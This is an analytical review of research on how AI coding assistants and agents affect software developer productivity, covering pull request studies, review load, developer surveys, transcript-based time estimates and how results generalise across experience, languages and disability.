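*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of doubling productivity within a year by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on their use of Cursor and Claude Code. It overcame its code review bottleneck by relying less on reviewers.

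The company hit its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But output barely changed when the order went out. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use.

Comparing adopters with colleagues in the same month gives a factor of 1.46 by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone, including people with no recorded AI use, at about the same time in early 2026. It might have come from AI use that wasn't logged, such as automated review, or from something else. He et al. therefore put the effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

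The evidence looks less certain than that range suggests. The simplest model gives an average increase of 42% after adoption, and allowing for company-wide changes each month lowers it to 22%. Two newer methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the usual threshold. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They may be right, but by the end very few non-users were left for comparison. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing. This pattern would be expected if AI helps, but also if productive people use it more.

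There is little sign that developers split their work to meet the pull request target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They worked slightly more days, but this accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from less than $2 per pull request to about $19.

The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Humans still reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11%).

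Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, rose by about 40% per developer, but pull requests overall rose faster, so the share that were reverts did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that less review was harmless, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of fixing it. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for a long time, especially when fewer people read the code.

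### Where the four studies agree

All four studies find that agents increase the number of pull requests. The figures below use the estimates closest to the effect of agents.

| Study | Whose work it measures | Pull requests | Evidence beyond pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early adopters at Microsoft | +24% | None |
| Chen and Stratton | Everyone at firms that adopted agents | +23% | At most 12% more finished tasks |
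| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* | Public work by users of interactive agents | +65% | 20% more releases |
| He and colleagues | AI users at one company | +46% | No rise in the share reverted |

Some of the differences are easy to explain. Chen and Stratton's 23% gain includes people who ignored the agents, so the gain for those who used them should be larger, as it was in the trials by Cui and colleagues. The study by He and colleagues covered a company that was unusually keen on AI and had many new projects. Developers there gained 44% in code created since 2022, but only a statistically insignificant 12% in older code. Public GitHub work includes hobby projects, where people can do much more by spending more of their free time on them.

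The studies disagree more seriously about review. Chen and Stratton find that more changes need revision after firms adopt agents, while He and colleagues find that pull requests labelled as AI-written take about 20% longer to get through human review but need no extra rounds of changes. Different review rules could explain this. A company that lets software approve routine changes will have a shorter queue than one that requires a person to approve each change. The first company may merge worse code, but it would still look better on a count of merged pull requests.

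The studies also differ on whether better models or practice explains the growing gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gain held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that the model was responsible. He and colleagues find that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after that release or two others. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last of the three releases, too few for a precise comparison. Accumulated use is also a poor measure of practice, because people who produce more code accumulate more AI-written lines. The sharp rise after the Opus 4.5 release is stronger evidence that better models explain the gains, at least for that model.

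### When the control group changes too

Even if reviewers at one company are reading less, agents may not be the reason reviews get thinner elsewhere. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after agents began contributing, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Suppose the average review falls from three comments to two in both kinds of project. From a before-and-after comparison, a researcher would conclude that agents had cut comments by a third, while difference-in-differences would give an effect of zero.

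Pull request descriptions did become 77% longer after agents came into use, and that increase remained after the comparison. Testing also improved slightly. The longer descriptions may not mean people took more care, because agents readily write long ones.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) interprets similar trends differently, as a sign that reviewers get used to agents and stop checking their work. Both studies draw on a public collection of agents' pull requests that *AIDev* (2026) describes, which includes tens of thousands of comments and reviews. The habituation study has a smaller comparison group, with only 207 human-written pull requests in July 2025, and it doesn't directly measure whether the agents' code was improving, which would make approving more of it sensible. Awan's larger control group makes habituation a less convincing explanation, at least in open-source projects.

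The comparison with the control group doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the decline. Developers in projects without visible agents may still have used AI to write code or help review it, and difference-in-differences removes any change that both groups share, whatever caused it. He and colleagues have the same problem with automated review, which reached nearly everyone at their company at once, so their estimate doesn't capture its effect.

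## Developers' own estimates and time savings inferred from transcripts

As AI tools reach nearly all programmers, researchers have fewer non-users to compare users with. They can instead ask users to imagine how their work would go without the tools. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues asked Copilot users how much they agreed that it made them more productive, but in newer surveys users estimate the effect as a number.

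METR asked technical workers several such questions in early 2026, and the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* gives the wording of three. For one, workers estimate how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. An answer of two months means a gain of 2x. To answer, a developer has to remember a month of work and guess which tasks they would have done by hand, done differently or dropped without AI. Someone who has used agents every day for a year may barely remember how long tasks used to take.

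### 3x by speed, 1.4x to 2x by value

METR ran its survey from February to April 2026 and got usable answers from 349 people. Only 87 were software engineers, while 129 were academics or PhD students. METR asked how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more valuable.

| What people estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, early 2026 | 3x |
| Value, early 2026 (three wordings) | 1.4x to 2x |
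| Value in March 2025, from memory | 1.3x |
| Value in March 2027, as a forecast | 2.5x |

Besides the question about months, METR asked people how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of their current value they could still produce without AI. The months and fraction questions should imply the same gain, since someone who needs two months without AI to match one month's work with it can produce half as much in a month. But the answers differed, and those to the fraction question implied the lowest gains. The typical gain ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the wording.

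Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and Usage of LLMs Among U.S. Tech Workers* (2025) has a similar mismatch. Its 1,963 respondents, surveyed between January and March 2025, estimated that language models had multiplied their productivity by 1.22. They also estimated that losing the models would cut their productivity to 0.88 times its current level, which implies a multiplier of only 1.14 (1 / 0.88).

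These figures suggest that METR's respondents were fairly accurate in recalling 1.3x as what people believed in March 2025. The belief itself could still have been wrong, since developers in METR's first trial believed something similar while AI was slowing them down.

### Who answered

About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also recruited through social media and its staff's professional networks, and from its own staff, who were far more willing to take part. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. As in the survey by Ziegler and colleagues, people with strong views were probably more likely to answer.

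To catch careless answers, METR gave each respondent points for oddities, such as reporting that they had used coding agents for longer than they had used any AI programming tool, or reporting shares of working time that added up to 150%. It removed the 10 worst of 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents had no oddities, but most of the main results hardly change with a stricter or looser cut-off. Answers to the different value questions were also moderately correlated. These checks can find people who contradict themselves, but not those who consistently believe in a gain that never happened.

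METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group it examined. They knew that developers' beliefs had differed from the measured results in the first trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate. They may instead have overcorrected, or had work that AI helps with less. If knowing about one earlier study can lower a person's estimate, such estimates must depend a good deal on expectations.

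METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described results that did not fit METR's sense of what agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. These cases don't show that the median of 1.4x to 2x is wrong, and METR considers averages that high plausible.

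### A ten-hour dashboard worth two hours

Gains in speed and value can differ widely even if everyone answers accurately. For example, a developer might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The gain in speed is tenfold, but the dashboard is a nice extra, worth only as much as the developer could otherwise have produced in two hours, so the gain in value is twofold. Without AI, the developer would never have spent ten hours on it, so nobody would have worked eight of the hours that AI appears to have replaced.

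This shift towards work that AI has made faster is called task substitution. METR (2026) separates the gain on "old tasks", those a person would do without AI, from the gain on "new tasks", those they choose once they have it. In one example, a developer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI, so the developer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, so doing some of both is worth more than doing only one.

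| Gain measured on | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours by hand / 4.8 hours with AI | 1.67x |
| Value | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24x |
| New tasks | 24 hours by hand / 8 hours with AI | 3x |

All three results are correct for the same developer on the same day. Measuring old tasks misses the benefit of doing more of the work that has become quicker, while measuring new tasks overstates the benefit because it values each extra pull request at five hours, more than the developer had thought it was worth. Inflation estimates similarly depend on whether economists price last year's shopping basket or this year's.

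The results always fall in this order if people know where AI helps and divide their time to get the most value. But a developer who overrates AI's help with a task may do more of that task and produce less value overall.

A small amount of substitution can greatly change the answer to a speed question. If a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI (36 + 120). That is a speed gain of 3.9x, even if AI didn't speed up the other 36 hours of work and nobody needed the website. METR was surprised that its respondents' answers about speed and value didn't differ more. Respondents may have been thinking partly of speed when they answered the value questions.

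One of the Financial Times newsletter's two columnists answered the months question by guessing that matching a month's work without AI would take an extra week. Three of those five days would go on work the columnist considered critical to quality, and two on extras that readers might not have missed. Leaving out the extras would reduce the gain from about 25% to 15%.

Company surveys often don't make this distinction. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks how much more people get done in the same time, so a respondent could honestly count the dashboard in full. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity boost, and said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including "nice-to-have tools" such as dashboards. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about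 risk, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed.

### Estimating the unaided time from transcripts

Researchers can also use an AI model to estimate time savings from transcripts. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from January 2026, all from seven of its own technical staff. GPT-4o summarised long transcripts but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR told it not to count failed or abandoned work, or time spent setting up agents.

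METR measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. If GPT-5 estimates that a day's results would take 12 hours by hand, and the person was active in 18 windows, or three hours, the time savings factor is 4.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for day-to-day variation. The approach follows Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which used 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai. By Claude's own estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%, a factor of 5.

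Anthropic acknowledges that its method can't count time that people spend on a task outside the conversation. METR's ten-minute windows also miss some of this time. If an engineer sends a request at 10:00, reads the resulting code for half an hour and types an approval at 10:35, METR counts two windows, or 20 minutes. The missing time biases the time savings factor upward, while counting a single quick message as ten minutes biases it downward.

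The person with the highest factor, 11.6, was active in Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours a day on 26 days of the month. Multiplying the factor by the daily hours gives about 130 hours of work by hand per day. This person often ran several agents at once, averaging 2.3 main agents. The others averaged 1.05 to 1.5 and had factors of 2.1 to 6.3. In one session, two typed messages led an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, which GPT-5 estimated would take 13 hours. Few people would do that by hand, and it seems unlikely that this person's work that month was as valuable as a year of someone else's.

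### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

METR treats each time-savings factor as an upper limit on how much more productive the person became, partly because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests from the sample and judged that three and a half of them, representing about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand, would not have existed without AI.

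The factor also covers only the work people chose to do with Claude Code. Someone with a factor of 4 who spends half of an eight-hour day in meetings and the other half coding with Claude Code gets 20 hours of work done in 8 (4 of meetings and 16 of coding), or 2.5x overall. If 47% of that coding were worth nothing, the four hours with Claude Code would equal only 8.5 hours of useful work by hand, and the overall gain would fall to about 1.6x. That assumption is harsh, since unnecessary work is usually worth something.

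GPT-5's estimates were probably too long as well. METR compared them with 34 human estimates, 26 of which came from staff judging their own sessions. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most were higher. The model tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaint, and it could not detect when a later session undid the work. It also estimated how long a generic experienced engineer would take, while METR's staff usually do tasks they specialise in and would have finished sooner.

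The people in this comparison also estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI, and none of them redid a task unaided to time it. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5's estimates resemble those of informed people, so the transcript method is open to some of the same errors as a survey.

The limit is "soft" because a person's true gain could exceed it. The transcripts leave out other AI tools, which might have helped that person even more with research or writing. METR also suspects that its first trial understated what AI can do because developers had to finish one task at a time, while someone using an agent can run several at once. Transcripts do include this parallel work, but they can't show whether the extra tasks were worth doing.

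### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adapted the method to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex agent between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It divided those hours equally among the days on which the contributor had saved changes for that pull request, then added up each person's hours for each day.

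The share of these contributor-days with at least 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% is only two days out of 101, and the share was 1% or less for the rest of 2025 before it rose to 5% in early 2026.

A day assigned 24 hours of unaided work doesn't prove that AI helped, even though nobody can work that long and also sleep. A programmer could work by hand for three days and save everything on the third, and Epoch's method would assign all 24 hours to the third day. Epoch has no independent record to check its allocation against. It also doesn't know how long anyone worked, so the rise from 2% to 8% does not mean that contributors became four times as fast.

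The three models ranked pull requests in almost the same order but gave different estimates of their size. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise over time is therefore more reliable than the level in any one quarter. Epoch calls the result an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. It adds that METR's check against human estimates does not directly apply here, since Epoch's models were given code changes instead of full transcripts.

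### The case for asking people

Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one in a week. They also reach the developers who turned down METR's second trial rather than work without AI, and they can capture benefits that don't show up in pull requests. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 78% of respondents said language models had made new tasks possible for them, and 69% called these tasks at least somewhat valuable.

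Researchers with better access to internal data still ask developers about their work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR spent 11 weeks in late 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using staff surveys and about 15 interviews alongside internal performance data.

The other Financial Times columnist objects that individuals can't easily see the value they create inside a company, because it depends on what colleagues do with their work. A programmer may feel twice as productive while the extra pull requests wait in a reviewer's queue. METR recommends instead asking managers or productivity researchers, who might see more of what happens to the work, although a manager who chose the tools has a reason to judge them favorably. METR also wants to survey the same people again. If they report a 2x gain in March 2027, after forecasting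 2.5x, that would at least show that their forecast was too optimistic.

METR tried to test its respondents' sincerity by asking how much pay they would give up to keep AI for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because Claude had estimated the salaries, employers receive much of the benefit, and nobody actually had to give up any pay. It suggests that a future survey could take AI away from some respondents for a month, which would also let them compare a real month without it to the one they had imagined.

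## How far the findings carry over to other programmers and tasks

More than a third of the people in METR's survey were academics or PhD students. METR's first trial followed 16 maintainers of mature open-source projects, and Peng and colleagues hired freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan. An employer has to judge how far these results apply to its own programmers, who weren't in any of the studies.

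The usual method is reweighting. Researchers estimate the effect separately for each group of people or tasks, and the employer then averages those effects using its own proportions:

expected effect = (effect in group 1 × share of group 1) + (effect in group 2 × share of group 2) + ...

Suppose AI raises output by 30% on unfamiliar code and has no effect on familiar code. A consultancy that does 70% of its work on unfamiliar code should expect a gain of 21% (0.7 × 30%). A company that mainly maintains its own product, with 20% of its work on unfamiliar code, should expect 6%. A trial with an even split would find a gain of 15%, which is too low for the consultancy and too high for the other company.

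Economists call such differences between groups heterogeneous treatment effects. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* points out that an average can hide that some users benefit greatly while others do worse. If AI reduced output on familiar code by 10%, the consultancy would still gain 18%, but the other company would lose 2%.

### Counting people or counting work

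The shares should normally be shares of work, because a programmer who produces little adds little to the total even after a large percentage gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they go from 101 commits to 112, a rise of 11%. (The paper puts this at 5%, because it divides the average change per person by the total for both.)

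The study's main results are averages across people. It also divides developers into quarters by how many commits they made before adopting each tool, so the results can be reweighted. The last row below shows each quarter's gain multiplied by its share of those earlier commits.

| Developers | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
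| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |
| Average across people | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Weighted by commits | +23% | +70% | +11% |

The most active quarter of programmers made between 67% and 78% of the commits, so the weighted figures mostly reflect that group's smaller gains. The results for that group alone would probably be even more useful to an employer, because the least active quarter made less than one commit a week, and few full-time programmers commit so rarely.

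### When the sum goes wrong

Reweighting works only if somebody has measured the effect in each group. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* relies on public projects. In a check against GitHub's internal data from November 2025, its method identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, and those people did most of their work with the agent in public projects. If programmers who work only on private code gain more or less than this group, reweighting the results will not show the difference.

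The method also fails when the effect depends on the company as well as on the people and tasks. Suppose a company gives agents to 5 of its 50 programmers in a trial, and those five open 40% more pull requests. Reviewers get only about 4% more work, which they handle easily. If the company then gives agents to everyone, reviewers get 40% more work. If they can handle only 10% more, merged pull requests will rise by 10%, so the trial's result doesn't carry over even to the same people doing the same tasks. A company with looser review might get nearly the full 40% increase.

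### Programming experience

Early studies of Copilot suggested that less experienced programmers gained more. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, Copilot cut the average time to write a small server by 56%, but the time saved fell by about 8 minutes for each extra year of professional experience.

The evidence that less experienced programmers saved more time is fairly weak. The result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063), and experience was one of eight characteristics that Peng and colleagues examined in a small sample. They also found that people aged 25 to 44 and people who coded for more hours a day saved more time. They suggest that Copilot could help people change careers. Together, the results favour older people who are new to programming, but the sample probably contained few of them.

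Measuring the difference in minutes can also make Copilot seem to help slower programmers more, even when it speeds everyone up by the same proportion. If a novice needs 200 minutes without Copilot and a veteran needs 100, and Copilot halves both times, the novice saves 100 minutes and the veteran saves 50.

The company trials by Cui and colleagues, which found 26% more pull requests overall, also suggest that less experienced developers gain more. Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that recent hires and developers in junior positions increased their output by 27% to 39%, compared with 8% to 13% for more senior developers. Junior developers were also more likely to use Copilot, which may explain part of the gap.

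Splitting the sample makes already imprecise estimates less precise. The combined estimate from Cui and colleagues has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. If the two groups were equally large and equally noisy, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 21 points. The reported gap is between 14 and 31 points, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

An engineer with 20 years' experience who joined Microsoft a month before the trial would still count as a recent hire. Such a person knows how to program but doesn't yet know the company's code, so some of the apparent effect of inexperience may come from unfamiliarity with the code. The distinction matters to a company that hires mostly experienced engineers.

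### Larger gains or less scrutiny

Dohmke and colleagues also concluded that less experienced developers benefit more from Copilot, but they relied on acceptance rates. They sorted users into fifths by how active they had been on GitHub before they started using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active fifth accepted 26.2%.

Activity on GitHub is a poor measure of experience. A senior engineer at a bank that keeps its code elsewhere could easily rank in the bottom fifth for activity, while a student who posts every exercise could rank near the top.

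Even if the bottom fifth are novices, they may accept a higher share of suggestions either because Copilot gives them more code they need or because they check it less carefully. The formula for the expected time with a suggestion, from the section on acceptance rates, shows how either could happen. Suppose a veteran would take 20 seconds to write a piece of code, needs 4 seconds to read a suggestion and 5 to edit an accepted one, and accepts 26%. The expected time is 4 + 0.26 × 5 + 0.74 × 20, or about 20 seconds, so the veteran saves no time. Suppose a novice would take 60 seconds to write the code, needs 8 to read a suggestion and 15 to edit an accepted one, and accepts 32%. The novice's expected time is about 54 seconds, a saving of about 6.

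Now suppose that the novice still accepts 32% of suggestions, but one in ten of those accepted contains a bug that the novice wouldn't have written, and each bug takes five minutes to fix later. This adds nearly 10 seconds per suggestion shown, making the novice about 3 seconds slower than without Copilot.

The timed exercise is better evidence than the acceptance rates, because the code had to pass 12 tests before the clock stopped. But the exercise supplied those tests, while in ordinary work a novice often has to decide what to test. Someone who can't spot a bad suggestion may not think of the test that would catch it.

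### Agents and experienced developers

More recent evidence suggests that agents may favour experienced developers. In Suproteem Sarkar's study of Cursor, more experienced developers accepted the agent's code at a slightly higher rate (6% for every 6.6 years of work). According to RDEL, this difference remained after controls for role, sector and seniority, but less experienced workers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions.

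A reversal makes some sense because an autocomplete suggestion usually fits a decision the programmer has already made, while a person using an agent has to describe a whole task and then judge a much larger change. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites observations of 19 developers using Cursor, in which those who handed over an entire task succeeded less often than those who split it into parts. Programmers learn with experience how to split a task well. This explanation also fits the Claude Code sessions described earlier, in which people who knew little about the task succeeded about half as often as others.

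Acceptance of agents' code is no better a measure of productivity gains than acceptance of suggestions. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access with 8 that did not, and found that organisations merged 39% more code each week after Cursor's agent became the default. That result is for whole organisations, so it doesn't show whether senior developers produced more of the increase than junior ones.

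*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) also covers only one level of experience. Its researchers observed 13 experienced developers using agents and surveyed another 99. Of those surveyed, 35 said they valued the extra speed, while 67 mentioned aspects of quality such as correctness or readability. Because the study didn't include novices, it is evidence that experienced developers find agents useful, but not that they gain more than others.

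In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the percentage gains from agents are much larger among less active developers. Activity is an imperfect substitute for experience, since a veteran who spends most of the week on private code would appear inactive. METR's first trial, in which AI made experienced maintainers 19% slower, had no inexperienced group for comparison, though it is often cited as evidence that experts gain less.

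Both patterns could be real. Suppose an agent cuts a task from two hours to an hour and a half for a senior developer, and from six hours to three for a junior developer. The junior saves a larger share of their time, but the senior might accept more of the agent's code because they gave it better instructions. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how developers with different experience work with agents. For now, an employer has no good reason to give agents only to junior staff or only to senior staff.

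### Programming languages

Copilot's acceptance rate in early 2022 was lower in TypeScript than in JavaScript and Python. Ziegler and colleagues thought this might be because TypeScript requires programmers to state what kind of data each part of a program handles. Ordinary editors can use that information to complete code without AI, so a language model has less to add.

The pattern was different at Zoominfo in late 2024, where TypeScript, Java and Python all had acceptance rates of just over 30%. Bakal and colleagues report rates from about 14% to 32% across a dozen languages. Go had the highest rate, though developers saw relatively few suggestions in it. Rates were lower for the web page languages HTML and CSS, the data format JSON and the database language SQL, and Bakal and colleagues say they do not know why.

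TypeScript's better results may reflect Copilot's newer models, Zoominfo's code, or both. Either way, a 2022 ranking of languages is a poor guide to how they rank now.

Acceptance rates also don't necessarily reflect whether the code is correct. Bakal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Copilot answered interview questions correctly about 60% of the time in Java and 30% in JavaScript, yet Zoominfo's developers accepted suggestions in the two languages at similar rates. Interview questions differ from everyday work, but a gap that large is a reason to be cautious about using acceptance rates by language to measure benefit.

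Programming language also explains little of the variation in how productive individuals feel. In their survey, Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance rates accounted for about 6% of that variation, and they attribute only 17% of that 6%, or about 1% of the total, to language.

How specialised the work is may matter more than the programming language. Zoominfo's developers found that Copilot struggled with logic specific to their business. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* attributes its disappointing results mainly to moving from the clean, benchmark-like setting of the researchers' previous work to a real company.

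### Knowing the code

METR's first trial has the most detailed evidence on familiarity. Before starting a task, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5, and the extent to which they could complete it from memory from 1 to 3. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated as familiar and on tasks that needed little outside reference material. Becker and colleagues collected these ratings only in the second half of the study and call the evidence moderate.

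The developers' comments suggest why. One asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, and it found a helper function the developer "didn't even know existed". Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, thought an agent could not possibly do better there. AI can save a lot of searching, but not for a maintainer who already knows the answer.

Task size also seems to matter. One developer said a large reorganisation of the code was "too big" for the AI, which introduced as many errors as it fixed.

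These results can't be used to predict what would happen to a newcomer. The ratings distinguish familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones, but everyone in the trial already knew the project, having made an average of 1,500 commits to it. Someone in their first week would have to learn where everything is as well as how to do the task, so an employer with many new staff would need an estimate from somewhere else. The tasks were also unusually small, because METR asked developers to divide anything longer than two hours.

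In the Google trial, engineers worked on code they had not seen before and took about 21% less time with AI, while METR found a slowdown on familiar code. The trials also differed in their tools, tasks and participants, so the gap between them isn't an estimate of the effect of familiarity, and reweighting the two results for a different mix of familiar and unfamiliar code would not be reliable. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies that concluded that the effects of AI depend strongly on the type of task, the developer's experience and familiarity with the code. This is probably right, but *Vibe Coding* notes that the smaller gains in some later studies could reflect better measurement as well as harder settings.

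### Projects that already used AI

A company that has used Copilot for years might gain less from agents than one that is new to AI. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) tested this in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* on open-source projects, most of which adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025. They sorted projects by whether a configuration file for Copilot, Cursor or a similar editor appeared before the first pull request from an agent. They used difference-in-differences to compare 401 projects new to AI, and 117 that had already used it, with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

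| Change after adopting agents | Projects new to AI | Projects with earlier AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

In projects new to AI, commits more than doubled in the month of adoption, and lines added stayed well above their earlier level for at least six months. Projects that had already used AI tools had a small rise for about three months, and by the sixth month their estimated commits were 35% below the level expected from the comparison. Code became harder to follow in both groups, but the projects with earlier AI tools seem not to have gained the extra speed.

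Chance probably doesn't explain the gap in commits. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the groups differ by 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.11 if the two estimates are independent.

It is less clear that the earlier tools caused the gap. Projects that already used AI were much more popular, with a median of 423 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) against 68 for the others, and had a median of 740 pull requests against 122. Popular projects tend to have stricter reviewers and more people to coordinate, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest may have limited how much of the agents' work these projects could merge. They may resemble the projects in METR's trial, where AI helped little even though many developers had never used Cursor before.

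The classification also depends on configuration files that many AI users never create. A project whose developers had all used Copilot since 2022 would count as new to AI if none of them had added one.

Microsoft's experience suggests that earlier use of AI doesn't rule out further gains. Its engineers had used Copilot in their editors for several years, and early adopters of terminal agents still merged an estimated 24% more pull requests. This may conflict less than it seems to with the finding on commits in projects with earlier AI tools, because the 95% interval for that finding runs from a fall of 14% to a rise of 23%. The measures also differ, since a few enthusiasts can merge far more code without much change in a whole project's total. A company that already uses AI can't simply add an agent study's estimate to the gain it thinks it got from Copilot, but it also has no reason to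 assume that agents will add nothing.

### Developers with disabilities

Most productivity studies do not report results for programmers with disabilities, whose gains could be larger or smaller than average. A programmer who finds typing painful may benefit greatly from having code suggested automatically, while one who uses a screen reader may find constant suggestions disruptive.

*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' public activity before and after 18 December 2024, when Copilot became free for all GitHub users. The researchers searched GitHub profiles for terms such as "deaf", "blind", "autism" and "ADHD", then read the profiles to check that people were describing themselves, which left 199 developers. They dropped the abbreviation "ADD" because it meant something else in all 51 profiles they checked, often leftover text asking the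 user to "Add a bio".

In six of the seven groups large enough to test, the median developer made fewer commits afterwards, but in five of those six also changed more lines of code. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only the increase in lines changed among people who described themselves simply as "disabled" remained statistically significant. Their median increase was 3,097 lines. Changes did not differ significantly between broader categories of disability, or between those categories and 70 developers who had not disclosed a disability.

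This doesn't show that Copilot made no difference. Several groups had only 13 to 22 people, too few to detect anything but a large effect. More importantly, the study compares periods before and after a price cut, and the researchers don't know who used Copilot in either period. Only 17% of the developers with disabilities mentioned any AI tool in their commit messages, and some may have been paying for Copilot since 2022.

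Commit data also doesn't capture some of the most important benefits. Sesari and colleagues cite interviews with visually impaired programmers, who relied less on sighted colleagues when they had AI but could find its mistakes harder to notice. In another study, visually impaired developers felt more in control with Copilot but were sometimes overwhelmed by its suggestions.

Studies that require people to have been active beforehand exclude those who may gain the most. One developer surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* wrote, "I'm on disability, but agents let me code again". Sesari and colleagues included only people with at least seven commits before Copilot became free, so anyone who had stopped programming would be missing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* leaves them out too, because a percentage gain from zero is undefined.

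Even a very large benefit to a small group would barely change the average for all programmers. In a 2022 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, 1.7% of respondents had a visual impairment. If AI raised that group's output by 50% and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain would be less than 1%.

### Using estimates from older tools

The studies cover three fairly different kinds of tool, and the best trials mostly concern the oldest.

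| Main kind of tool | Studies | Data from |
|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | Ziegler and colleagues; Peng and colleagues; Dohmke and colleagues; Cui and colleagues | 2022–2023 |
| Inline completion, newer models | Bakal and colleagues | Late 2024 |
| Completion with editing on request | Paradis and colleagues | 2024 |
| Chat-based editor with an early agent | Becker and colleagues, first trial | Early 2025 |
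| Agents | Agarwal and colleagues; Chen and Stratton; He and colleagues; Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 2025–2026 |

Becker and colleagues compared their first trial with six earlier studies, and only theirs had definitely used a model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By late 2026, even the models in that trial were far behind the best available.

An older estimate is easiest to justify when people still use the tool in the same way. A bank that allows inline completion but bans agents could reasonably start from the results of Cui and colleagues, though the model behind the completions has changed. Those results are a much weaker basis for forecasting the effect of Claude Code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, interactive agents raised commits about three times as much as autocomplete did. The gains among interactive agents ranged from 43% with Copilot's agent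 mode to 199% with Claude Code, though the two attracted different developers.

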